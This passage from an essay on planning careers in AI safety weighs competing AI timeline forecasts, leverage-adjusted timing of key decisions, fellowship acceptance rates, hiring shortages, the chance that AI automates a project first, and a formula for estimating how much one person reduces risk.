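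But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment by now. Their record suggests that AI abilities arrive earlier than forecast, but it is weaker evidence of how soon those abilities change the rest of the world.

Toby Ord uses a milestone of that second kind in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, given in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, is for the full automation of AI research and development, which could come much earlier than the changes Ord describes.

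| Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, cited in an interview by 80,000 Hours | Automated AI research and development | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, cited by Multiplier | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
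| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Ord advises against trying to decide who is right, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Many of the experts have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and when Ord wrote, his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave it a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A planner can use these four probabilities directly in the rule, whereas the median alone would leave out most of Kokotajlo's forecast.

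A planner can also reasonably average forecasts. If she trusts two people equally, and one gives short timelines a 60% chance while the other gives them 10%, her own estimate is 35%. At that estimate, she should invest under the first three rows of the sprint-or-invest table and sprint under the last. She would learn more by finding out which row describes her than by refining the 35%.

Ord warns against using the uncertainty to justify adopting whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also warns against waiting for the evidence to settle the matter, since it probably won't do so until the events have begun.

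### From the arrival of AI to the decisions about it

A reader told Ord that his milestones were too vague, because people might argue for years about whether AI was capable of taking over. Ord replied that he wanted a date by which a person must have had their impact. He said that with a more precise milestone, such as AI doing 99% of remote jobs, someone would still have to work out how it relates to that date.

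Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes estimating when the important decisions will be made. A period's decision importance is how much of the eventual outcome its decisions settle. This importance is spread over many years, because some important decisions have probably been made already and others will come after AI is very powerful, when people decide how to use it. The newsletter then adjusts for leverage and calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

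The calculation starts with Greenblatt's rough view that 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% afterwards. This timing is noticeably later than his forecast for automated research. The calculation then multiplies each share by a leverage weight, which is how much work counts if the decisions come in that period. The weight is 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one-third afterwards. The last step rescales the products to add up to 100%.

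| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Two arguments support the high early weight. If the decisions come soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person matters more. People also know more about what they are dealing with, including which companies and political leaders will probably be involved and roughly how the AI will work. The support for the specific weights is much weaker. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the newsletter, they may be totally wrong.

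Its example is a student who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options are equally good, because seven years of work at normal effectiveness equal five years at 1.4 times that.

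Decision importance alone slightly favours the degree. The job lets her work on all the decisions up to 2036, for a score of 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the degree she misses the decisions before 2029, but her training multiplies the remaining 45 by 1.4, for a score of 63. Once she includes leverage, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, because her help is worth most in the years she would spend studying.

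The job wins as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, so the result doesn't depend on the weight being exactly 3. With a weight of 3, the degree would have to make her twice as effective to tie with the job. The result is also sensitive to dates. Even with equal leverage in every period, the job would win by 64 to 63 if only four percentage points of decision importance shifted from after 2036 to before 2029. The November forecasts are a reason to consider that shift.

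The example's assumptions about the job are more doubtful. It treats a new official as having as much influence in her first month as in her eighth year. If she would spend 2027 learning the basics, missing that year would only slightly reduce her influence on decisions made then, although she would also miss the experience. The example also counts her work only towards decisions made in the same period, but a memo she writes in 2028 might shape a law in 2031. Finally, it assumes that she has an offer of a relevant job. If her only other offer is in an unrelated field, the degree may well get her into relevant work sooner.

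Multiplier doesn't rule out taking a master's degree, and it leaves open whether the field as a whole has the wrong balance between short and long timelines. A degree is flexible, because it remains useful if the decisions come late. Research designed for a distant future is riskier, because the researcher also has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

### Whether short timelines really offer more leverage

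Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes the idea behind the early weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates two kinds of impact:

- Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
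- Trajectory impact comes from making a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

The usual argument for focusing on short timelines considers only how much risk a person can remove, but preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the world then falls under a dictatorship. The note estimates the chance of avoiding four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a breakdown in society's ability to reflect on and reconcile its values. In one person's estimates for 2027, the chances of avoiding each are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, for a combined chance of 21%. For 2035 they are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, for a combined chance of 27%. By these estimates, a future without a takeover is worth about 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in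 the 2027 one. By a second person's estimates, it is worth 54% more.

Both people value the 2045 scenario less than the 2035 one, mainly because they think China is more likely to lead by then and that extreme concentration of power is much more likely if it does. Someone who disagrees about China will get a different answer. The note acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines first.

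If success in the early period is worth less by a factor of 1.29 or 1.54, as these estimates suggest, the leverage weight in the DIAL calculation falls from 3 to about 2.3 or 1.9. Both are well above 1.2, so the student should still take the job. Forethought's point about the value of the future is correct, but its effect on its own is too small to change her decision.

The note has other arguments for later dates. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. People would also understand the problem better by then. But governments would probably be spending more too, leaving less for any one person to add. Many people who worry about AI risk now have influence because they work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, and they could lose it if a government took over development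 or the lead passed to China.

Forethought gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately should plausibly focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and later they may be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. People working on trajectory impact should tentatively aim for 2045 or so, because their work is worth more in scenarios where takeover is less likely. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one, the same improvement is worth a third more in the late one.

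A reply to *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter saw about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years. They also argued that riskier futures usually offer more chances to reduce risk, and that work aimed at short timelines stays useful if AI arrives late, whereas the reverse is less true. The counterargument they found most persuasive was that a large share of effort should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, and that longer timelines might offer more leverage there. That is close to Forethought's position, so the dispute is largely about which problem a person should work on.

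Another reply was that the field spends too much effort on solving alignment and too little on gaining time. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, and the more valuable a pause becomes. If this is right, a planner worried about 2028 might do more by campaigning than by doing a quicker version of the research she would otherwise have done.

### Projects that take five years or more

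Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may have become too reluctant to start slow projects. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, including the time to sell the idea, write it, publish it and let it spread. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time and make the book too late. Allowing for that chance reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%.

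With shorter timelines, the loss is larger. Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would cut the book's value in half. But if the book would have been four times as valuable as her next best project, and that project pays off immediately, the book is still worth twice as much. The two are equally valuable when the chance of being too late reaches 75%. These figures leave out the extra leverage of early work, which Ord accepts can matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

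Toby Ord can point to some successes. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now meets people working on major risks who say it inspired them. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and hundreds of people now work in the field. These examples are all successes, though, and a fair estimate would also include failures, such as books few people read and organisations that closed after two years.

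Someone who starts a long project also has to plan for a different world. By 2035, other companies might lead in AI, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want. Ord therefore recommends being less keen on plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, and less willing to compromise one's values to please them. He also advises against public statements that would look foolish if AI took longer than expected. His argument is most useful to founders, writers and academics with an unusually promising idea, and gives much less support to someone who wants to spend five years on a qualification because it feels safe.

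### The best year to aim for

The three scenarios in Todd's May interview with 80,000 Hours differ in how soon AI can do AI research. In the shortest, people at the frontier companies are right that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher within a couple of years, which leads to AGI between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, they have underestimated the bottlenecks, growth in computing power slows a little, and AI can't do this work until the early 2030s. In the longest, current methods stop working well, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress plateaus for perhaps several decades.

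Todd suggests that most people aim for somewhat later than the shortest scenario. Some people say everyone should act as though that scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it. But a student who has just started university might not have graduated by 2029, and after ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. Her ability rises with time while the leverage of work on AI falls, and Todd puts the best year for her impact where the two cross.

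More exactly, it is worth waiting another year only if her ability grows by enough to outweigh the fall in leverage. Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year. Her ability must then grow by more than 25% to make the wait worthwhile. In this invented example, it grows by 50% a year for three years, then by 20%, then by 10%:

| Years from now | Ability | Leverage | Ability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
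| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.51 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 0.41 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 0.33 | 1.46 |

She should aim to be ready in three years if the decisions are equally likely to fall in any of these years, and earlier if they are much more likely to fall next year. A senior civil servant whose ability grows by only 5% a year should start now, because each year she waits makes her less useful. Todd likewise advises that younger people should generally give more weight to the middle scenario, while established people can concentrate on the shortest one.

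The choice between starting early and becoming more capable is easier when a job is useful now and also builds career capital. For example, in about 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement, which he thought suited him better, and now almost wishes he had taken the advice. Many of the people who did take it became more capable by working on AI early, and are now senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments.

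A planner can add such a job to the sprint-or-invest calculation as a third path. In the version where investing achieves 10 if timelines are medium, suppose a junior post in a ministry's AI team would achieve 4 if timelines are short and 8 if they are medium. At even odds, the post's expected value is 6, compared with 3.5 for sprinting and 5 for investing.

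## Choosing a piece of work before a job title

Once a planner knows which decisions matter and roughly when they will be made, it is usually better to choose a piece of work first and then ask which job, if any, would let her do it. A vacancy appears on a job board only after an organisation has noticed a need, decided to meet it and found the money. Some of the most useful gaps she has identified won't have reached that stage.

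A piece of work here means a task that produces something another person can use, such as a test, a draft clause or a completed hiring round. "AI governance" is too broad to start on, and the title "policy analyst" leaves open what the analyst would write and who would read it.

### From a gap to a product

One gap on the December 2026 map is a test of what counts as a "significantly" more capable model, which Amodei's proposed waiting period would need. A planner could turn that gap into work in five steps:

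1. Write down what the decision-maker lacks. Here, a congressional office lacks a definition that it could put in a bill.
2. Find out who is already supplying it, and what they are leaving out.
3. Describe the smallest version that somebody could use. An eight-page memo that applies three possible definitions to the last ten major models would do, and it would show which releases each definition would have delayed.
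4. Ask whether AI will do the work before she can.
5. Ask which role would let her make it. It might be the job she already has, a short contract, a particular post in government, or no role at all.

The second step takes more than a web search. *Many kinds of work one could do to make AI go better* is a planning document that someone wrote for their own career and published. Its main table lists areas of work, the biggest uncertainty about each, and who is working on it. Several entries in the last column read "Nobody?" Everyone may have overlooked these areas, but a few people may have tried them and given up, or someone may be working on them privately.

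She can write to the people closest to the problem and ask whether they would use a comparison of three definitions if she finished it by the end of January. A busy person can answer that in a minute, whereas asking how she can help leaves the planning to them.

The same document lists types of work separately from areas. Its author doubted that they should ever do mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but thought they might still do something to support it. Separating the type of work from the area is useful because people often rule out a whole problem when they are only unsuited to its best-known job. A good manager, for example, could help an interpretability team without running experiments.

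The missing input may also be dull. Thomas Hochman, a think-tank researcher in Washington, spent a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental departments to find out how they used flexible permits. He found the work soul-destroying, but by his account it led to an executive order and a new law. Most fact-finding doesn't lead to a law. Still, officials needed facts that nobody had bothered to collect, and the same could happen with AI.

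### Whether to stop applying for jobs

Some people in the field would advise a planner to stop applying for jobs and start doing the work if she expects powerful AI soon, keeps getting rejected, can motivate herself and has enough money to live on. Such a person can spend months learning to look competent when she could have been useful. If she can show that she is reliable and offers free help with a problem a project actually has, the project will probably accept. A milder version treats a job as one way to become good at solving a problem and to show others that she can.

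Applying takes a lot of time. In the *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant to MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, recorded spending four hours on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test. The applicant didn't get an offer. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

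Applicants together spend roughly 200 hours for every offer. This assumes that everyone spends four hours on the form, the 90% who pass the first stage take the coding assessment, the 36% who reach the third stage apply to mentors, and the 24% whom a mentor then considers more closely do a work test. The average is then about 11 hours per applicant, because most leave before the longest stages. If all of them had spent 22 hours, the total would be about 385 hours per offer. The estimate is rough because it combines one person's hours with a later group's results. Two hundred hours is five working weeks, which is long enough to make a first version of many small products.

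She may still want to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* points out that her own chance may be well above the average. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship itself, recommends an expected-value calculation. Suppose a place would be worth 400 hours of her time. With a 15% chance of getting it, applying is worth 60 hours, far more than the application takes. With a 3% chance, applying is worth 12 hours, and she could spend the time about as well on something else. If she would otherwise fill in a different application, she should compare the value of the two.

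### What a title provides

Some work is impossible without the right position. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, for example, though anyone can write a clause for it. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and found that one kind of safety work can't be learned outside frontier AI companies: reducing a model's harmful outputs without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Engineers do this work in private systems, and the companies fill many of these posts from their existing engineering staff. Someone who wants to do it should probably seek an ordinary engineering job at such a company, even if the job title has nothing to do with safety.

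Some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs. Most American policy jobs also require living in or near Washington. A planner who wants to design inspections that would let the United States and China check each other's data centres can write a first draft from public information. But without a clearance, she may never learn what American intelligence agencies can already detect. If the clearance will take a year, she should apply for the post now and write the draft while she waits.

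A well-known employer also makes later moves easier. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* compares working in a senator's office as an expert on new technology with helping to organise an AI policy fellowship. The fellowship work may do more good, but the senator's office impresses people who have never heard of AI safety and can lead to jobs that the fellowship work wouldn't. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and creating the organisations they need. It is generally easier to move into it from research or policy than to go the other way.

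Applying for jobs also provides information. A work test lets a candidate try the actual work for a few hours, and interviewers' questions show what an organisation cares about. Someone who spends two years on courses and independent projects without applying for anything may be protecting herself from rejection. If she applied and reached the final interview three times, she would have evidence that she is a competitive candidate, which courses wouldn't give her.

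She can learn much less from an early rejection. Reviewers at the largest fellowships have thousands of applications and little time for each. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance. Similar programmes also look for different things. One rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence about her ability, but ten rejections at the same stage from different employers would be a good reason to change something.

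### When to start with the work

A planner can start a project without the job title if the first version needs only public information, she already has the skills to make it, and somebody has said they would use it. She should look for the position first if she needs legal authority, private data, a security clearance, close supervision or a salary. Many people can keep a job while giving the project a fixed number of hours a week.

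The answer often depends on money. Suppose she has $12,000 in savings and spends $2,500 a month. Her savings would last nearly five months, but if she needs three of those to find a job afterwards, she can afford less than two months of full-time unpaid work. She should set that limit before she starts, because it is harder to leave a project once people rely on it.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how slow this route can be. Marais, a freelance web designer, began moving into AI safety in late 2025. For about six months she treated her paid work as a side project while she redesigned an events page for one organisation and a whole website for another. She also took courses, had two career-advice calls and went to a conference, where people told her the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid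 contract in the field.

Marais worries that few people will persist for that long, and that organisations can exploit people who need to work for free and feel they ought to make sacrifices for the cause. A reader who had followed a similar path asked whether the system selects people who can withstand months of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. It seems to, and that is a drawback of telling everyone to just start. Another reader suggested short paid contracts, for example to write a communications strategy or simplify an organisation's hiring, so that newcomers could pay their rent while both sides found out whether the arrangement worked.

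Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public. Ben West, who hires generalists, shared her doubts and replied that candidates should show they have succeeded at the work they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. Someone who wants to run events, for example, should run one. Writing makes more sense for aspiring researchers and policy analysts, though a junior official may do better to earn colleagues' trust first.

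Choosing the work first can also help a planner get the title. In its interviews, MATS found that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. They pay little attention to ordinary academic references, because professors describe all their students as brilliant. Making a small product with someone in the field can earn a planner the kind of recommendation that sending many applications wouldn't.

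### Where employers are short of people

Employers seem most short of experienced people who can manage others. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports on two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers had the most trouble filling senior posts in management and operations, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. At least one nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, which is hard if nobody there has managed a growing organisation before.

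The shortage of senior people also limits how many juniors can enter the field. According to the MATS interviews, each experienced researcher can supervise only a few people well. Organisations therefore prefer candidates who need little supervision, and turn away promising beginners even when there is money to hire them.

Fellowships are producing beginners quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, of around 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

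Evidence for other kinds of work is patchier:

| Kind of work | Evidence of a shortage | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Employers told MATS that technically strong candidates often lack direct government experience | MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work |
| Research management | Organisations find these managers particularly hard to hire, and they needn't be great researchers | They still need some knowledge of the research |
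| Communications | Policy staff spend much of their time explaining technical issues to non-experts | A communications specialist with over 20 years' experience replied to Marais that she hadn't seen the shortage people describe |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 people distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Foundations may be unable to grow much faster without losing quality |
| Information security | Nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board asked for these skills | AI's own abilities in cybersecurity may change what employers need |

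Operations may not be an easier option for a new graduate who can't get into research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds that many generalist openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. One person who replied to Marais said that if demand for generalists were really so high, nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get a job. They suggested saying that the field is short of "highly skilled generalists", which is more accurate.

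Employers usually want knowledge of the field as well as management experience. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons. A senior manager has to understand why an organisation makes its decisions, which can be very unusual if its leaders think humanity could go extinct within ten years. People also tend to work better when they believe in the mission. Small teams have little time to train anyone. Well-defined jobs, such as running payroll or setting up computer systems, require less knowledge of the field. An experienced finance manager may therefore find it easier to enter the field than a general "operations person" of the same age.

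Some of the shortage may come from where employers look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no groups of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades, citing the Sierra Club, an environmental group with chapters in every American state. A planner with that background could reasonably apply even though no advertisement mentions it.

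This evidence is also less independent than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* was written by someone who had been around the field for four months, and it openly relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS. Employers can also say they face a shortage without committing to hire anyone. A planner learns more from one employer who has twice failed to fill a post and would pay her to do the work.

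### Competition and the size of the field

Acceptance rates differ between and within programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many technical research fellowships below 3%. MATS accepted a larger share in summer 2026, but the figure depends on the research track:

| MATS track | Applicants | Offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
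| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so these numbers overlap. They are a reason to doubt that policy is the easier option for people who can't get into technical work. But they don't show that any given person would have better odds in empirical research, because different people apply to each track.

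Nobody has published a reliable count of people working on AI safety in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. In the same article, it says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time roles in AI safety. Many people entered the field in other ways, so the total may now be well above a thousand, unless the two figures define the work differently.

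Even if 2,500 people work in the field, this year's fellows are a large addition. About 80% of MATS's earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety. If 2,000 people complete fellowships in 2026 and the same share go on to work in the field, it will need jobs for 1,600 of them. The true number is probably lower, because MATS is unusually prestigious and some people do more than one fellowship. But anyone who hopes to become a junior researcher should still expect many well-trained competitors for jobs in 2027.

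Vacancies are growing too, though the most striking figure covers much more than work on existential risk. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said at a conference in autumn 2026 that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The article's examples include a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, paid up to $325,000, an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules in areas such as child protection, paid up to $285,000, and a Google job in child and family safety policy. Protecting children from harmful products is valuable, but most of that work wouldn't affect whether humanity loses control of AI. We also can't tell from a percentage how many vacancies there were to begin with.

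At the same conference, Shapero said that employers face "a sea of applicants" who look much alike, because they use AI tools to present themselves as they think employers want (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). The 30% increase is relative to the period before the pandemic and covers all kinds of jobs. If AI can make anyone's application look good, employers have more reason to ask what a candidate has made and who can vouch for it.

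### Will AI do the work first?

A planner could spend two years preparing to fill a real gap and then find that AI can already do the work quickly. To anticipate this, in the fourth step of the procedure she estimates when she could deliver each main task in a project and how likely AI is to do it well enough by then.

Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the figure would reach about 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. Two measurements are a poor basis for a trend, and staff may have started giving the agents different tasks. Still,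 someone preparing to do research tasks of this length in 2029 should worry that agents will be able to do them by then.

The results also varied a lot by task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models to users. A job title such as "research engineer" covers both tasks, so she needs to apply the filter to the tasks she would do.

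Anthropic published a broader estimate in September 2026, reporting that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This suggests that directing and checking research will matter more and carrying out someone else's plan will matter less. It doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers, because people supervised the work and the company based its estimate on ratings from its own models.

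The employers MATS interviewed a year earlier had similarly noticed that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and someone had to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to research. Given what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, a planner should probably give more weight to the two-year estimate than to the five-year one.

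This is a problem for beginners, because people have usually learned judgment by doing junior work. She can partly solve it by choosing projects where she has to decide what to test, check the AI's work and explain the result to someone who will use it. She will make mistakes, but she will be practising the part of the job that employers expect to last.

Strategy researchers can leave some questions for later. There may soon be a hundred times as much capacity for this research as there is today, because AI will do most of it, so any question that people can safely decide after that can wait. For example, nobody needs to work out now how to divide distant galaxies between countries. But Congress may vote on a waiting period before AI has made policy advice cheap and reliable, so a definition for the bill is worth writing now.

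A project can be worth doing now even if AI might eventually do it. A 50% chance that AI will do it far better before anyone needs it roughly halves the value of doing it now, and few projects are still worth doing if the chance is 90%. But it is hard to be that sure, because AI might become very good at engineering well before it is good at policy, people outside the AI companies might not have access to the best models, or the decision might come early.

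The work matters only in futures where AI doesn't do it in time, so she should picture those futures when she designs it. People in them may be less prepared than average, which would make her work more useful, or events may be so chaotic that nobody reads her memo. People who have thought carefully about this disagree on which is more likely, and she can reasonably use the simple discount until she has a view.

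Some work also takes time however capable the AI is. An AI can draft an inspection agreement in minutes, but American and Chinese officials still have to learn to trust each other, and somebody has to build the monitoring equipment. Getting security clearances and building coalitions take time too. These projects are worth starting early, even if AI will eventually write all the documents.

### Three projects

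Suppose a planner has spent six years managing projects at a software company. She can read code but doesn't write much, and she wants to help make Amodei's proposals work if Congress adopts them. She has listed three gaps and applies the procedure to each.

Her first idea is the memo on what "significantly more capable" should mean. Companies already publish test results, and OpenAI has suggested using perplexity as a measure, but two congressional staff members tell her nobody has shown them how different definitions would have applied to past models. She could produce the eight-page version in about 60 hours of evenings and weekends, without changing jobs. AI can already collect the test results and draft most of the text, so her contribution would be choosing the definitions, checking the figures and finding out what the staff need. If a member of Congress later wants to put her definition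 in a bill, someone on that member's staff will have to take it further.

The second gap concerns embedded evaluators. If the law requires every frontier company to have them, the independent organisations that supply them will need more staff. She writes to one of these organisations and learns that its research director spends two days a week on hiring. The smallest useful product is one completed hiring round, so she offers to run one on a paid three-month contract. AI could arrange the interviews and compare CVs, but she would still have to persuade good candidates to apply, call their references and work out with the director what the job requires. She needs a role this time, because she would handle private information about applicants. She already has the management experience that employers say is scarce, though she would have to learn a lot about AI safety first.

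Her third idea is software that adapts a company's alignment tests to each new model. It would be valuable if it worked, and she would enjoy learning to build it. But several research groups are already working on similar tools, and she would need about two years of study before she could contribute. Much of the work would be coding tasks that take a few hours each, and OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at tasks of that length. She would also be too late to influence any decisions made before 2029.

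To compare the three, she gives each a value as if AI weren't going to do it, and multiplies that by the chance that AI won't do it before she delivers. The numbers are invented:

| Project | Ready in | Value without automation | Chance that AI does it first | Value after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on definitions | Two months | 10 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Hiring round for evaluators | Three months | 12 | 10% | 10.8 |
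| Software for alignment tests | Two years | 30 | 80% | 6.0 |

The software was worth more than the other two projects together before the filter, but it comes last afterwards. It would come first again if she put the chance of automation below 64%, so she should ask a couple of engineers who build such tools whether 80% is reasonable. They might also tell her that someone needs to check whether the AI-written tests measure the right thing, which would be a different and perhaps better project.

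The hiring round ranks first on these numbers, but the organisation might say no. She can write the memo whatever it decides, and the 60 hours won't prevent her from taking the contract. So she offers to run the hiring round, gives the director two weeks to reply, and starts on the memo that weekend.

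## Estimating what one person changes

The planner in the last example ranked her projects in invented units. That was enough to choose between a memo and a hiring round, but it can't tell her whether either plan deserves several years of her life. For that she needs a rough figure for how much her work would lower the risk itself. She can get one by multiplying five numbers:

Reduction in risk = chance of reaching a useful position × chance that a relevant decision is open while she is there × pivotal probability × size of the change in risk × share that would not have happened anyway

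Pivotal probability is the chance that one person's contribution changes a decision's outcome. If a set of test results raises the chance that a company adopts a safeguard from 40% to 42%, the results have a pivotal probability of 0.02. The last factor accounts for the chance that somebody else would have produced similar results.

Suppose she is thinking of joining an organisation that tests AI models. She hopes her test results would persuade a rival company to copy Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. She writes down a guess for each factor, and a place to look for a reference case, meaning a similar past attempt whose result somebody recorded:

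| Factor | Guess | Where to find a reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a useful position | 0.3 | People with similar experience who applied for such jobs |
| Decision open while she is there | 0.5 | How long similar decisions stayed open, and forecasts of AI progress |
| Pivotal probability | 0.02 | Occasions when outside test results reached a company before it decided |
| Size of the change in risk | 0.5 percentage points | Models of how far a waiting period delays dangerous AI |
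| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | What the employer would do if she turned the job down |

The product is an expected reduction in risk of 0.00075 percentage points, or 7.5 in a million. She has a 15% chance of being in the job while the decision is open. Her overall chance of being there and changing the decision when nobody else would have is about 1 in 670. If she does change it, the risk falls by half a percentage point.

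Each guess should assume that the earlier steps have worked out, and some guesses are easier to check than others. Acceptance rates are a starting point for estimating the chance of getting a job. Someone who sends five applications, each with a 7% chance of success, would have a 30% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The actual chance would be lower because employers look for many of the same things.

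The chance that the decision is still open depends on AI timelines. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argued in November that in a substantial share of futures, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, and she needs a year to find the job and six months to learn it, 0.05 would be a better guess for this chance than 0.5. But a company can reconsider a waiting period every time it trains a model, so she might get several chances to influence the decision.

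To estimate pivotal probability, she could look up ten occasions when a company received outside test results before a release. If the company changed its plans twice, and about five teams had contributed each time, she might start from 0.2 ÷ 5, or 0.04. She may find that the company has never changed its plans after outside tests. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) addresses the same problem for national elections decided by a single vote, and shows that forecasting models can use data on ordinary elections to estimate the chance. In a simplified version, if one election in 50 ends with a margin of under 1,000 votes either way, an exact tie has a chance of roughly 1 in 100,000. Her equivalent of a close election might be a release that the company postponed because of its own tests, or a small safeguard that it added because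 of outside tests.

### Which guess matters most

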